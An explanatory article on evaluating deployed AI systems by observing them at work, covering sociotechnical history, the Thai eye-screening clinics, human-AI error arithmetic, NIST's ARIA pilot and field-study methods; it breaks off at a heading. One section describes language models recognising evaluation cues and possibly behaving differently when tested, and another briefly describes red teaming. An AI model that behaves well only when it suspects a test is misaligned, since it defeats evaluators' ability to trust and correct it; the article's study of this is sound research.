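# Evaluating deployed AI systems by observing how they are used at work

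## What is studied when an AI system is observed at work?

Workplace observation evaluates AI products by studying how people use them for real tasks in hospitals, offices and software teams. Researchers look for safety-relevant behaviour, meaning anything the system does, or leads people to do, that can raise or lower the chance of harm. They watch the work, interview the workers, read the records the work produces, and trace how AI outputs influence decisions. They do this because tests before release cannot capture what happens when people use a system alongside colleagues and under rules and deadlines. The methods come mostly from industrial sociology, anthropology and safety science, and long predate the AI products.

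Suppose a council office that arranges home care for older people buys a tool that records a social worker's visit and drafts a case summary from the recording. The tool is a *deployed system*, which means an AI product in real use, including its model, settings, interface and connections to other software, such as the link that adds each draft to the client's file. Before the sale, the vendor probably ran a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run on a system outside its place of use. For example, the vendor might have scored the tool's summaries of 500 old transcripts against summaries by experts. A *field study* takes place where people do the work, on real tasks, and relies on observation, interviews, records or a mix of them. For example, a researcher might spend six weeks beside the social workers while they edit drafts.

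Nobody in the office can see the model's *internals*: its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values it computes as it runs), its training data and whatever else its outputs do not show. The council's IT manager could not find out whether the model ever trained on care records. The office has *black-box access*, the ability to see or choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, but not its internals. The manager can only give the model a test recording and read the summary. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn from black-box access.

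The remaining terms concern people. *Oversight* is the work people do to direct, check, correct or stop an AI system, as when a social worker compares a draft with her own notes before signing it. *Overreliance* is accepting AI output that the person should have rejected or checked. For example, the social worker might sign a drait that says her client lives with a daughter, when the daughter moved out last year. A *workaround* is an unofficial way of working that people adopt because the system or the procedure does not fit the task. If the approved tool cuts summaries off at one page, for instance, a worker might paste the recording's transcript into a private chatbot account.

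### The whole job as the unit

To find out whether this tool is safe, workplace researchers would usually study more than the model or the social worker. They would study the whole work process, from the visit to the decision about how much care the client gets, including everyone and everything involved. This approach, called sociotechnical analysis, treats people, organisation and technology as one system and looks for causes in how they interact. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) took as the basic unit the set of activities that forms a functioning whole, rather than the single jobs into which a manager could divide it. Trist also separated three levels of study: the primary work system (such as a department or service unit), the whole organisation, and the wider society. The council office belongs to the first level, but a budget cut at the second could easily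 affect it.

The choice of what to study affects which causes evaluators identify. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief by Oduro and Kneese from the research institute Data & Society, recounts two autonomous vehicle crashes that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had examined through the official US accident reports. Both vehicles had appropriate technical safety measures, but the human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly, and the investigators attributed the crashes to this. An engineer who inspected only the vehicles might well have passed both.

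### One summary, followed to a decision

In the council office, an 82-year-old client tells the social worker that she manages the stairs most days, and mentions a fall in the bathroom in March.

The model turns this into "manages stairs independently", dropping the words "most days" and with them the reason for concern. Such faults are hard to reproduce. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that AI outputs can vary under identical input conditions. A manager who reruns the recording may get a correct summary and conclude that nothing is wrong.

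Observers also study the product's settings. Suppose the council chose a 200-word template with fixed headings, none of them about falls. The draft then leaves out the fall in March, even if the model would have included it in a free-form summary. Another setting deletes the recording after a day to protect privacy, after which anyone checking the draft has only the social worker's notes and memory to compare it with. Neither choice looks like a safety decision. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses earlier user studies and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, to connect developers' design choices with workplace harms the developers may not have intended.

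The draft then reaches the social worker. She was at the visit, so she could catch both errors, and on a quiet morning she probably would. At half past five, with six drafts waiting, she only checks that the text makes sense. The wrong sentence reads well and nothing shows that another is missing, so she can easily miss both errors. If she signs, and harm follows, the result is a *joint failure*, a harmful error that has got past both the AI system and the person meant to catch it.

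Once she signs the text, it stands in the client's file as a professional's observation, perhaps with no sign that software wrote it. A colleague who takes over the case can't check it against their own memory of the visit. If the tool also reads earlier summaries when it drafts new ones, it repeats the error in the autumn as established background.

Finally, a panel that has never met the client decides how many hours of care she gets. It reads that she is independent and has had no recent falls, and cancels her morning visit. Even if the summaries are accurate, the panel may be using them in a way nobody tested. The office may have introduced them as a memory aid for social workers, and the panel may have since begun to rank clients by them.

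Each step calls for different evidence. A test recording might reveal the model's fault, and the settings page would show why the fall was missing, but only someone in the room would see how the social worker read the draft. People can also correct an error at a later step. A panel member who telephones the client before cutting her hours corrects the error without knowing there was one, and a study that counted only failures would miss this.

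### Safety, productivity and usability

A lot of research on AI at work is not about harm. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) uses interviews with 22 knowledge workers at Microsoft and surveys of 1,534, mainly to study which qualities people value in their human colleagues and in their AI tools. In the council office, a productivity study would measure how many minutes the tool saves per visit, a usability study would test whether a social worker can find and correct a sentence without help, and a safety study would examine whether clients come to more harm or less. A tool could be fast and pleasant to use and still put clients at risk by omitting every mention of a fall.

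Productivity and careful checking can compete for staff time. Suppose the tool saves twenty minutes a visit and the manager adds a visit to each day. The productivity figures improve, but staff still need time to read drafts carefully, and checking is easy to cut because a checked summary and an unchecked one look the same in the file. The experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted described a tension between competitive pressure and necessary oversight. Their report also cites a warning from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale. These opinions about monitoring in general make it plausible that time pressure reduces checking in an office like this one, but finding out whether it does requires observing the office.

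Usability affects safety in a similar way. If correcting a draft takes nine clicks and approving it takes one, the interface discourages users from overseeing the system's work.

### Where the approach comes from

Sociotechnical analysis began in British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, was studying how the newly nationalised industry might raise output. Productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and learned that men in a seam called the Haighmoor had reorganised their work. When he told the institute, Trist visited at once. Under the usual "longwall" method, mechanisation had broken up the miners' old teams and put them in large groups where each man did one task, coordinated by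 supervisors who had become coercive. In the Haighmoor, small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Trist reports low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there, in sharp contrast with the conventional faces of the same pit.

Better roof control had made a different mining technique possible in that seam, so the safety record cannot be attributed to the groups alone. But the case showed that the same level of machinery allows more than one way of working, and that how a workplace divides its tasks may contribute to its accidents. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, who later studied pits in north-west Durham, traced the approach to that first project and the paper that came out of it, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951), by Trist and Bamforth.

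Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, brought computers into this line of research. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) examined people's first encounters with a large photocopier that had an "expert help system" attached. The designers had assumed that users follow a plan. The system asked what the user wanted to copy, picked a matching procedure, and displayed it one instruction at a time, moving on when it detected the effect of the expected action, such as a closed cover. Suchman argued that people instead work out what to do from the circumstances in front of them, using instructions as one resource among several. She called this situated action.

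The system could detect a closed cover, but not how the user had interpreted the words on the display. Some instructions called for actions it could not detect at all. When a user misread one of these, the error went unnoticed, and she took the appearance of the next display as confirmation that everything so far was correct. Similarly, a modern log can record that the social worker clicked "approve", but not her reading of the draft. In 1989 Suchman founded a research group at Xerox. Szymanski and Whalen recount that it gave ethnography, the close first-hand study of how a group of people lives or works, a firm base there. According to Anderson, Suchman's lasting argument was that detailed observation of ordinary users deserved a place beside the abstract "user models" designers relied on.

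Safety science distinguishes work as planned from work as done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, calls these "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" and traces the idea to French ergonomics of 1955. Everyone imagines their own work before doing it and quickly corrects the picture when it turns out wrong. It is harder to imagine other people's work at another time and place, as anyone who writes a procedure or configures a summary template must do. Hollnagel advises studying the gap rather than closing it, because it shows how conditions shape the work and where the hazards lie. On this view, a workaround is treated first as evidence about the procedure and only then as a breach of it. The gap alone does not show whether a particular workaround makes clients safer.

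The most recent strand is the ethnography of algorithms, which developed around systems whose owners would not open them to outsiders. Seaver's *Algorithms as culture* proposed studying algorithms as diffuse arrangements of people and technology, using tactics that work from an outsider's partial view and do not require "access". Christin's *The ethnographer and the algorithm* set out three such strategies, including "algorithmic refraction", which examines what changes when software, people and institutions meet.

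### Where it stands in 2026

NIST described AI systems as "inherently sociotechnical" in its 2023 risk framework. In March 2026 it published the report by Rao and colleagues (AI 800-4) on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six categories, which apply to the council's tool as follows.

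| Category of monitoring | What it covers | In the council office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Summaries get worse after a model update |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Drafts arrive hours late |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Social workers sign without reading |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | An outsider gets at client recordings |
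| Compliance | Fit with laws, rules and standards | The tool keeps recordings longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Care hours fall across a whole region |

Field studies bear most directly on the human-factors category. NIST found that human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the papers' content, and drew a wider range of complaints than any other category. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the area is underexplored. The evidence is modest, because the staff worked from notes rather than recordings of the workshops and found papers largely by following citations from a few starting points on monitoring. This method could have missed older research on people and machines, and the report itself repeats a warning that useful work may exist under other names. The study of people therefore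 seems thin specifically within the literature that calls itself AI monitoring.

The council office example illustrates the specific gaps. Participants wanted to know who the users are, how they change their behaviour as they get used to a system, and how well people and AI perform jointly over time. Some employers do not know which tools their staff use, because staff with an approved system still take certain queries to personal accounts. Asking users would not help much, because participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy ones to answer.

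Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods for this kind of monitoring, including field studies. They also described obstacles to it. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from human-subjects rules, and by then the technology has changed.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The specialists broadly agreed that research with people produces valuable evidence, though technical researchers tended to value it less. Such research remains rare in their field, which they blamed mainly on a shortage of time, money and access to participants. The agreement may be somewhat overstated, since the interviewees had volunteered and were probably already interested in such work.

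Some groups are now trying to make observation routine. Data & Society's *AI on the Ground* programme includes close observation of how AI tools change reasoning in scientific laboratories. At Virginia State University, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation is developing large-scale testing and structured observation of AI in use, according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026). That paper also proposes a method for choosing what to evaluate in a given workplace. The method has so far been demonstrated on a hypothetical public-sector case, and trials under real staffing and budgets are still to come.

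## Why can a system that passes its tests still cause harm at work?

Suppose the vendor of the council's summary tool tests it on 500 old transcripts and reports that experts judged 95% of the summaries accurate. That figure describes the tool's performance on those transcripts under test conditions. The council cannot judge how much risk it is taking on from the score alone, because harm to clients also depends on the recordings the office feeds into the tool, where the drafts go next, and what the social workers do with them.

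The tool could also turn out safer in the office than its score suggests, if colleagues catch most of its mistakes. When software acts alone on standard inputs, and the testers drew their cases from the same source, the score is probably a good estimate of the risk. It becomes less reliable as more people and procedures come between the output and the possible harm.

A better test, with more transcripts from the council's own files, would help with the recordings but do much less about the drafts and the people who read them, as the history of one medical product illustrates.

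### Eleven clinics in Thailand

In the late 2010s Google had a system that examined photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. It had an obvious use in Thailand, where there were about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients and a nurse who sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere could wait ten weeks for an answer.

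*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied what happened when 11 clinics began using the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited clinics in two provinces, watched nurses screen patients, and interviewed the nurses. A separate study examined the system's performance at the same time, with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

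The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse any photograph below a quality threshold, a sensible precaution against wrong readings. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described patients waiting since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in two hours.

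None of these problems was a misdiagnosis. If testers calculate accuracy only on the images a system grades, the figure leaves out every patient whose image the system rejects. The harm came from the combination of a cautious threshold, a dim room and a rule that sent every ungradable case to an ophthalmologist. The team changed the rule, which required no change to the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records to make sure a referral was necessary.

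The researchers worked for the company that built the system, which is a reason for some caution, although they published unfavorable findings about it. The clinics were also taking part in a supervised trial, so everyday use might well have involved more problems.

The system's accuracy held up in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with retina specialists re-reading every image as a safeguard. The system caught 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Retinal Physician's 2026 review, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that between 8% and 39% of images in that study were rejected, and again mentions lighting, connections and disrupted workflow. So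 a model can match specialists in the field while the service around it still struggles. Google kept using the system, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports more than 200,000 patients screened worldwide.

Researchers have since run the kind of test that the vendor's reply calls for, using local cases. Retinal Physician describes an independent evaluation of eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. All eight had the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in Europe. They caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced disease, but wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits without visible disease, depending on the system. Buyers could not have predicted this difference from the CE mark. In England, where 2.2 million people are screened each year, the best system would remove about 1.7 million visits from the human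 graders' queue, while the worst would remove only 572,000.

A test like this answers most of the question about inputs and gives a fair estimate of the workload, but it cannot show how carefully graders read when they receive more than half of the healthy patients as suspected cases.

Working conditions can also favour a product. The same review cites a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral to an eye doctor. The benefit came from removing a second appointment, so it could not have been predicted from an accuracy score.

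### When the person and the AI miss the same hazard

People affect the result through what they ask as well as what they do with the answer. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, describes a study in which chatbots working alone identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy. When volunteers used the same chatbots to identify the conditions, accuracy fell below 35%, which the article attributes to how the volunteers prompted them. The volunteers were not patients in pain, so the drop could be larger or smaller in practice.

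A person can also make a mediocre tool useful. The benchmark LabSafety Bench tests whether models can spot dangers in scientific laboratories. Its developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects that laboratories also have people, who get tired and overlook things, and that a hazard slips through only if both the person and the AI miss it.

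Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%. If their errors are independent, meaning the researcher is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the AI catches it, both miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of hazards. Adding an AI that fails the benchmark therefore cuts the missed hazards by more than half. Radpour also considers a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half of all hazards. An AI that misses 30% reduces the share that both miss to 15%.

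The multiplication relies on two assumptions about people. The researcher must search just as carefully after the AI has reported nothing, and must act on every correct alarm. Radpour recognises that both can fail, and calls it the most dangerous situation when people defer to wrong outputs and the errors become correlated. Dropping the assumptions gives a more general sum:

*hazards missed = (share the AI misses × how often the person misses those) + (share the AI flags × how often the person dismisses those)*

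Suppose the AI flags 60 of 100 hazards, and its all-clear makes the researcher relax, so that half of the 40 it misses get past the researcher too. That is 20 hazards, as many as the researcher would miss working alone. If the researcher also dismisses one in ten of the AI's correct alarms, perhaps after too many false ones, another 6 get through. The total is then 26, so the laboratory would have been safer without the tool.

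| Situation | Missed by both | Flagged, then dismissed | Total missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | – | – | 20 |
| With AI, independent errors | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| With AI, its all-clear lowers the researcher's guard | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The same, and one correct alarm in ten dismissed | 20 | 6 | 26 |

Strictly speaking, the 6 dismissed hazards are not joint failures, because the AI caught them. They do the same damage.

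Shared blind spots can also produce the 20 that deference produces. If the AI and the researcher both overlook the same things, such as a build-up of static that leaves no visible sign, the AI could miss everything the researcher would have missed anyway. The tool then adds nothing but does no harm. The number can rise above 20 only if the tool changes what the researcher does, so deference deserves more attention than shared blind spots.

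The sum also shows that if the researcher dismisses one correct alarm in ten, the tool helps only when they catch more than 65% of what it misses. A benchmark score can't show whether a laboratory meets that threshold. The AI's 40% comes from testing the model, but the other two rates depend on the workplace. A researcher who inspects the bench before opening the AI's list will probably search more independently than one who starts from the list. Radpour treats false alarms as a nuisance rather than a danger, which seems to understate the risk, because people who see thirty false alarms a week may begin to dismiss more of the true ones.

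Estimating those rates takes a field study, or at least an experiment very close to the real job. Logs show what people accept, but someone also has to find out which hazards were really there, independently of both the AI and its user. The Thai study had expert graders to settle the correct reading for each patient, though its two detection rates don't show how often the system and the specialists missed the same patient. Most offices have no such independent check, and hazards may be few. Suppose a study finds 50 hazards, the AI misses 20 of them, and the person misses 10 of those 20. The true rate at which people miss the hazards that the AI missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If people dismissed no alarms, the total would be 12 to 28 missed hazards in every 100, a range too wide to show whether the tool helped.

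There is evidence that people and AI can work well together. Radpour cites clinical research in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% after doctors began using AI support. How far this result applies to a chemistry laboratory, or to a council office at the end of the day, depends on how people there check the output.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that an AI behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. That is reasonable for a retinal model, which cannot distinguish a test photograph from a clinic photograph of the same kind. It is less safe for recent language models, which can pick up signs that they are being evaluated and may act differently as a result. Researchers call this test awareness. The signs can be ordinary details, such as an inbox with only five emails or a password left too conveniently in a file. If a model behaves well because it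 has recognised a test, its score measures only how it behaves when tested.

Developers of language models, including Anthropic, have reported that their models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. But the more often a model is suspicious, the fewer unsuspecting cases testers have for comparison, and the harder it is to tell from the test itself whether suspicion changes the model's behavior.

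Ordinary use removes much of this problem, because a real client's file contains years of inconsistent notes, misspelt names and half-finished forms that nobody arranged to see what the model would do. A model may still mistake an odd but genuine request for a test, and could cause harm if it then takes less care because nothing seems to be at stake. A study can also reveal that the model is being evaluated, for example if the council saves its drafts in a folder called "AI evaluation pilot", or a social worker reads the study's consent notice aloud at the start of a recording. Researchers can avoid this by keeping their paperwork away from anything the AI reads.

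Rare situations are harder to study in the field. Testers create artificial situations, such as one in which a model could falsify a record to finish a task, because these seldom come up on their own. An observer might spend six weeks in a council office without seeing one. A field study therefore gives the best evidence about how a model behaves in routine work, but much less evidence about the unusual situations that worry testers most.

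### People in the test: NIST's ARIA pilot

One compromise between a fixed test and observation at work is to have real people use the system on invented tasks. NIST tried this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The 2024 plan widened the study from the model alone to the model and its users together. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications.

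The pilot had three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST gave each application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it in the ordinary way for as long as they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire. This field testing was not a field study, because nobody was using the application as part of their job.

The tasks were everyday stand-ins for more serious risks. One application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which NIST (2025) told its red teamers represented protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Its fixed prompts included a request for barbecue recipes suitable for someone with coeliac disease and another for burgers "the more raw, the better". A trip planner represented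 the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods, and red teamers might try to get it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues according to whether an application had broken its rules. Before calibration, they recorded 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 judgements in which they could not decide. If trained annotators with a transcript and a written rule have this much trouble with dialogues about dinner and television, a hurried user would presumably have more.

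NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into what it calls a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, each level summarises the one below, and at the top is a single score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. A reader who doubts the top score can trace it back to the individual answers. In the published examples, the trip planner scored 0.72 in model testing, 2.88 in red teaming and 2.36 in field testing, while the meal planner scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80. A buyer who saw only the model testing results, which came from fixed prompts, would have thought the trip planner less risky and the meal planner more risky than either of the other tests indicated.

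The scores don't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The meal planner was tested on only eight fixed prompts, several of them deliberately awkward, and people planning their own dinners may rarely ask such things. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) add in *Branching Out* that, without better methods for capturing uncertainty, the trees are better suited to describing a system than to ranking systems.

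In field testing, the trip planner's risk score was 1.67 based on the testers' answers and 3.06 based on the annotators' labels. The meal planner showed a similar gap, but for the television application the testers' answers gave the higher score. The two groups answered different questions, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Still, the trip planner's gap may matter for oversight, because people who ask an application for travel facts may have trouble noticing when those facts are wrong.

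An ARIA-style test of the council's tool might have social workers record visits with actors and then correct the drafts. That would show whether they notice when a draft leaves out a fall, without putting any client at risk. It would be harder to reproduce the six drafts waiting at the end of the day, or the panel that reads the summary a month later. In September 2026 NIST made the approach easier for others to copy by publishing the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of such an evaluation. The programme does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

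### What benchmarks do better

The strongest argument for benchmarks is that a field study can begin only once people are using the system, and by then someone may already have been hurt. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) criticise fixed benchmarks in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, but defend testing before release because problems found early are cheaper to fix and developers have more ways to fix them. They compare it with medicine, where regulators require laboratory work before a drug reaches vulnerable patients, then collect reports of side effects that no earlier trial could have caught. Such reports linked a Covid-19 vaccine to heart inflammation in young men.

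Benchmarks are also repeatable. In the University of Michigan white paper *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) credit them with consistent results that allow fair comparison between models. If a vendor updates its model on a Friday, the council could have the 500 transcripts run again by Monday, but it could not repeat six weeks of observation in that time. Some questions also suit only a test, such as whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a poison, because no one should wait to see whether it gives them to a real customer.

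Benchmark tests are usually cheap to run, though less so than they were. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within hours. Weidinger and colleagues note that a single run of HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Eight months of visits to 11 clinics would probably cost at least as much and would cover only one product.

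Tests can miss harms partly because of what developers have chosen to measure. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from the end of 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Test designers could improve on that, and they can use field studies to decide where to start. Once the researchers in Thailand knew that poor light was a problem, anyone could assemble a set of dim photographs and test the next version on it in an afternoon. Similarly, Weidinger and colleagues suggest that if monitoring shows that people misunderstand working code, testers can begin to score how readable the code is.

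This exchange depends on information from the workplace reaching benchmark developers, and often it does not. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers hoped their benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparison between companies and help hold those companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone was using them. One had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether other developers had adopted it, and so had little reason to maintain it.

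Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark after publication. It gives each dataset an expiry date because it believes a prompt stops being a fair test once it is public and models can train on it. Another developer had worked with mental health experts and found that even they struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Collecting more transcripts would not resolve that disagreement, because a safety score depends on someone's decision about what is unsafe, and the people affected by the product may disagree with that decision.

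Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent the field. Their account still counts against treating public benchmarks as the main evidence of safety, because they had good reason to defend those benchmarks. The participants who worked in industry did not rely on published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They used red teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could revise as the product changed. Companies rarely share this material, so a council choosing between two summary tools may have only the public scores and what it can observe in its own office.

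## How is a workplace observation study carried out?

A workplace observation study starts with a question about harm. The researchers then decide whom to watch, what to write down and how to test their explanation of what they saw. An invented benefits office illustrates these steps. When someone claims disability support, a clerk scans the form and supporting letters into a file. Overnight, an AI tool turns the file, often forty pages long, into a half-page summary with links to the documents. In the morning, a claims officer grants or refuses the claim. Real agencies already use AI for similar work. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites a Code for America assessment that found AI in document processing, fraud detection and eligibility work across US states.

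### The question and the map

The researchers ask whether, when a summary leaves out something that would change the decision, the officer finds it before deciding. They choose this question because "Is the tool safe?" is too broad to answer by watching people.

To answer that, they need an independent check on what each summary left out. An experienced colleague agrees to read the whole file for every observed claim the same evening, without seeing the summary or the decision. Decision letters don't go out until the next morning, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

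Next, the researchers map the official workflow from the procedure manual, the training slides and the vendor's documentation. For each step, they note who acts, what information that person has and what record the step leaves. According to the manual, the clerk scans the documents, the tool summarises them, the officer reviews the summary and the supporting documents, and the office sends a letter. The researchers can then compare the real work with this map.

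Official documents usually leave a lot out. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) drew a map of a Dutch city's welfare-eligibility tool, mainly from the city's public register of algorithms. They gave printed copies to six people from the city, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups. The six added complaint routes, political bodies and support organisations, and one asked what the software's "incident reports" contained. In the benefits office, nobody who checks the map thinks to ask what happens to a letter that arrives after the tool has written its summary.

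### Sites, shifts and cases

A short visit before the study begins can save a lot of time. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a tool that suggested how urgently UK family-doctor practices should handle patients' online requests, and who should handle them. At some practices the researchers struggled to find anything relevant to watch, because staff had not made the new features part of their routine. Some practices had doctors sort the requests while others used administrative staff with clinical support, so findings from one practice might not apply to another. Delays also pushed the evaluation from spring into winter, when staff had little time to spare.

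The benefits researchers choose a larger office, where clerks scan documents and officers decide claims, and a smaller one, where the same people do both, because this difference might matter. They visit on the Monday after a public holiday, an ordinary Wednesday and the last day of the month, when targets fall due. They also ask for unusual claims, such as renewals and claims that include handwritten letters or documents in other languages.

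Researchers may never see unusual cases unless they look for them. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a study at Singapore General Hospital, from December 2024 to May 2025, of a tool that turns consultations into clinical notes. The tool could transcribe five languages, but the researchers observed consultations only in English, Mandarin and Malay, so their observations can't show how well it worked for patients who spoke Tamil or Cantonese.

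Because the researchers choose hard days and odd claims on purpose, the share of failures they see will not be the office's overall failure rate.

### Ways of watching

Researchers can watch work in several ways, and each one changes the work a little.

| Technique | What it captures | What it disturbs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing: following a worker and watching | The order of actions, interruptions, help from colleagues | The worker may take more care than usual, and often gives no reasons |
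| Participant observation: doing the work alongside the staff | How pressure and confusing screens feel, and the informal advice that new staff get | It takes training and time, leaves little chance to write notes, and the researcher's mistakes can hurt people |
| Contextual inquiry: asking questions during the task | Reasons, while the details are fresh | Questions interrupt, and "Did you check the letters?" may prompt a check |
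| Think-aloud session: the worker says what they are thinking during a task | What the worker notices, expects and doubts | Talking slows the work, and habits are hard to put into words |
| Video or screen recording | Exact timing, scrolling and glances, which several people can review | It records private information, takes many hours to analyse and misses whatever is out of shot |

The benefits researchers mostly shadow officers. They save their questions until the officer has finished a claim, because a question halfway through could prompt the check they want to study. They hold think-aloud sessions on copies of old claims, where slow work does no harm. One researcher also spends two weeks scanning letters with the clerks and learns that late letters go into the file but the tool doesn't run again. The clerks had never mentioned this because they assumed everyone knew.

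The choice of technique often depends on how much access researchers can get. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Two researchers shadowed five of the doctors for up to four hours each. The other 12 could not or would not host observers, so they demonstrated their software on a screen, with a test patient's record where possible, and talked through a typical appointment. A demonstration lets a doctor explain unusual cases that might not come up in four hours, but it probably leaves out things the doctor no longer notices doing.

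On-site observers may also miss AI use that staff hide from their employers. *Configuration Work* (2025) invited workers to a studio outside the workplace to re-enact how they used language models, partly because people censored themselves at work. The workers could speak more freely there, but a studio does not reproduce the workload of a real job, such as a queue of claims.

### What goes in the field notes

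Field notes should separate what the observer saw from what the observer inferred. For example, "The officer read the summary, did not open the letter and clicked Refuse" describes only what the observer saw, so it stays useful if the observer's explanation turns out to be wrong. "The officer ignored the letter" adds an inference, since she may not have known the letter existed.

A printed sheet helps observers record the same things each time. Huang and colleagues used one with fields for the type of appointment, the scribe's setup, what people said and did, where they looked, and what the doctor entered afterwards. The benefits researchers' sheet might look like this for three claims:

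| | Omission caught | Omission missed | Summary never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Monday, 4:10 p.m., 22 claims waiting | Wednesday, 10:20 a.m., 4 claims waiting | Thursday, 2 p.m., 9 claims waiting |
| Seen | Officer A sorts the document list by date, opens a hospital letter, then reads the summary. Grants the claim. | Officer B reads the summary and opens two linked bank statements. Refuses the claim for lack of medical evidence. | Officer C opens last year's decision and the new form. Renews the claim in three minutes. |
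| Heard | "That's not in here." | "Nothing medical, so it's a no." | Nothing |
| Inferred | Checks the list out of habit | Believes the summary covers the whole file | Distrusts the summaries |
| Officer's answer afterwards | "I always start with the newest letter." | "The green tick means it's complete." | "Renewals are quicker from last year's decision." |
| Evening check | The letter proves eligibility and arrived after the summary | A late hospital letter proves eligibility | Nothing important missing |

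Officer B's claim is a joint failure, and only the evening check reveals it. The office withdraws the refusal before the letter goes out. The observer's guess about Officer C was wrong, or at least incomplete, which is easy to see because the guess is recorded in its own row.

A study of AI use could easily leave out Officer C. Huang and colleagues left the room whenever a patient refused consent or a doctor decided not to use the scribe, so they could not watch those appointments. In the benefits office, a summary that nobody opens neither misleads nor helps anyone.

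### From notes to a finding

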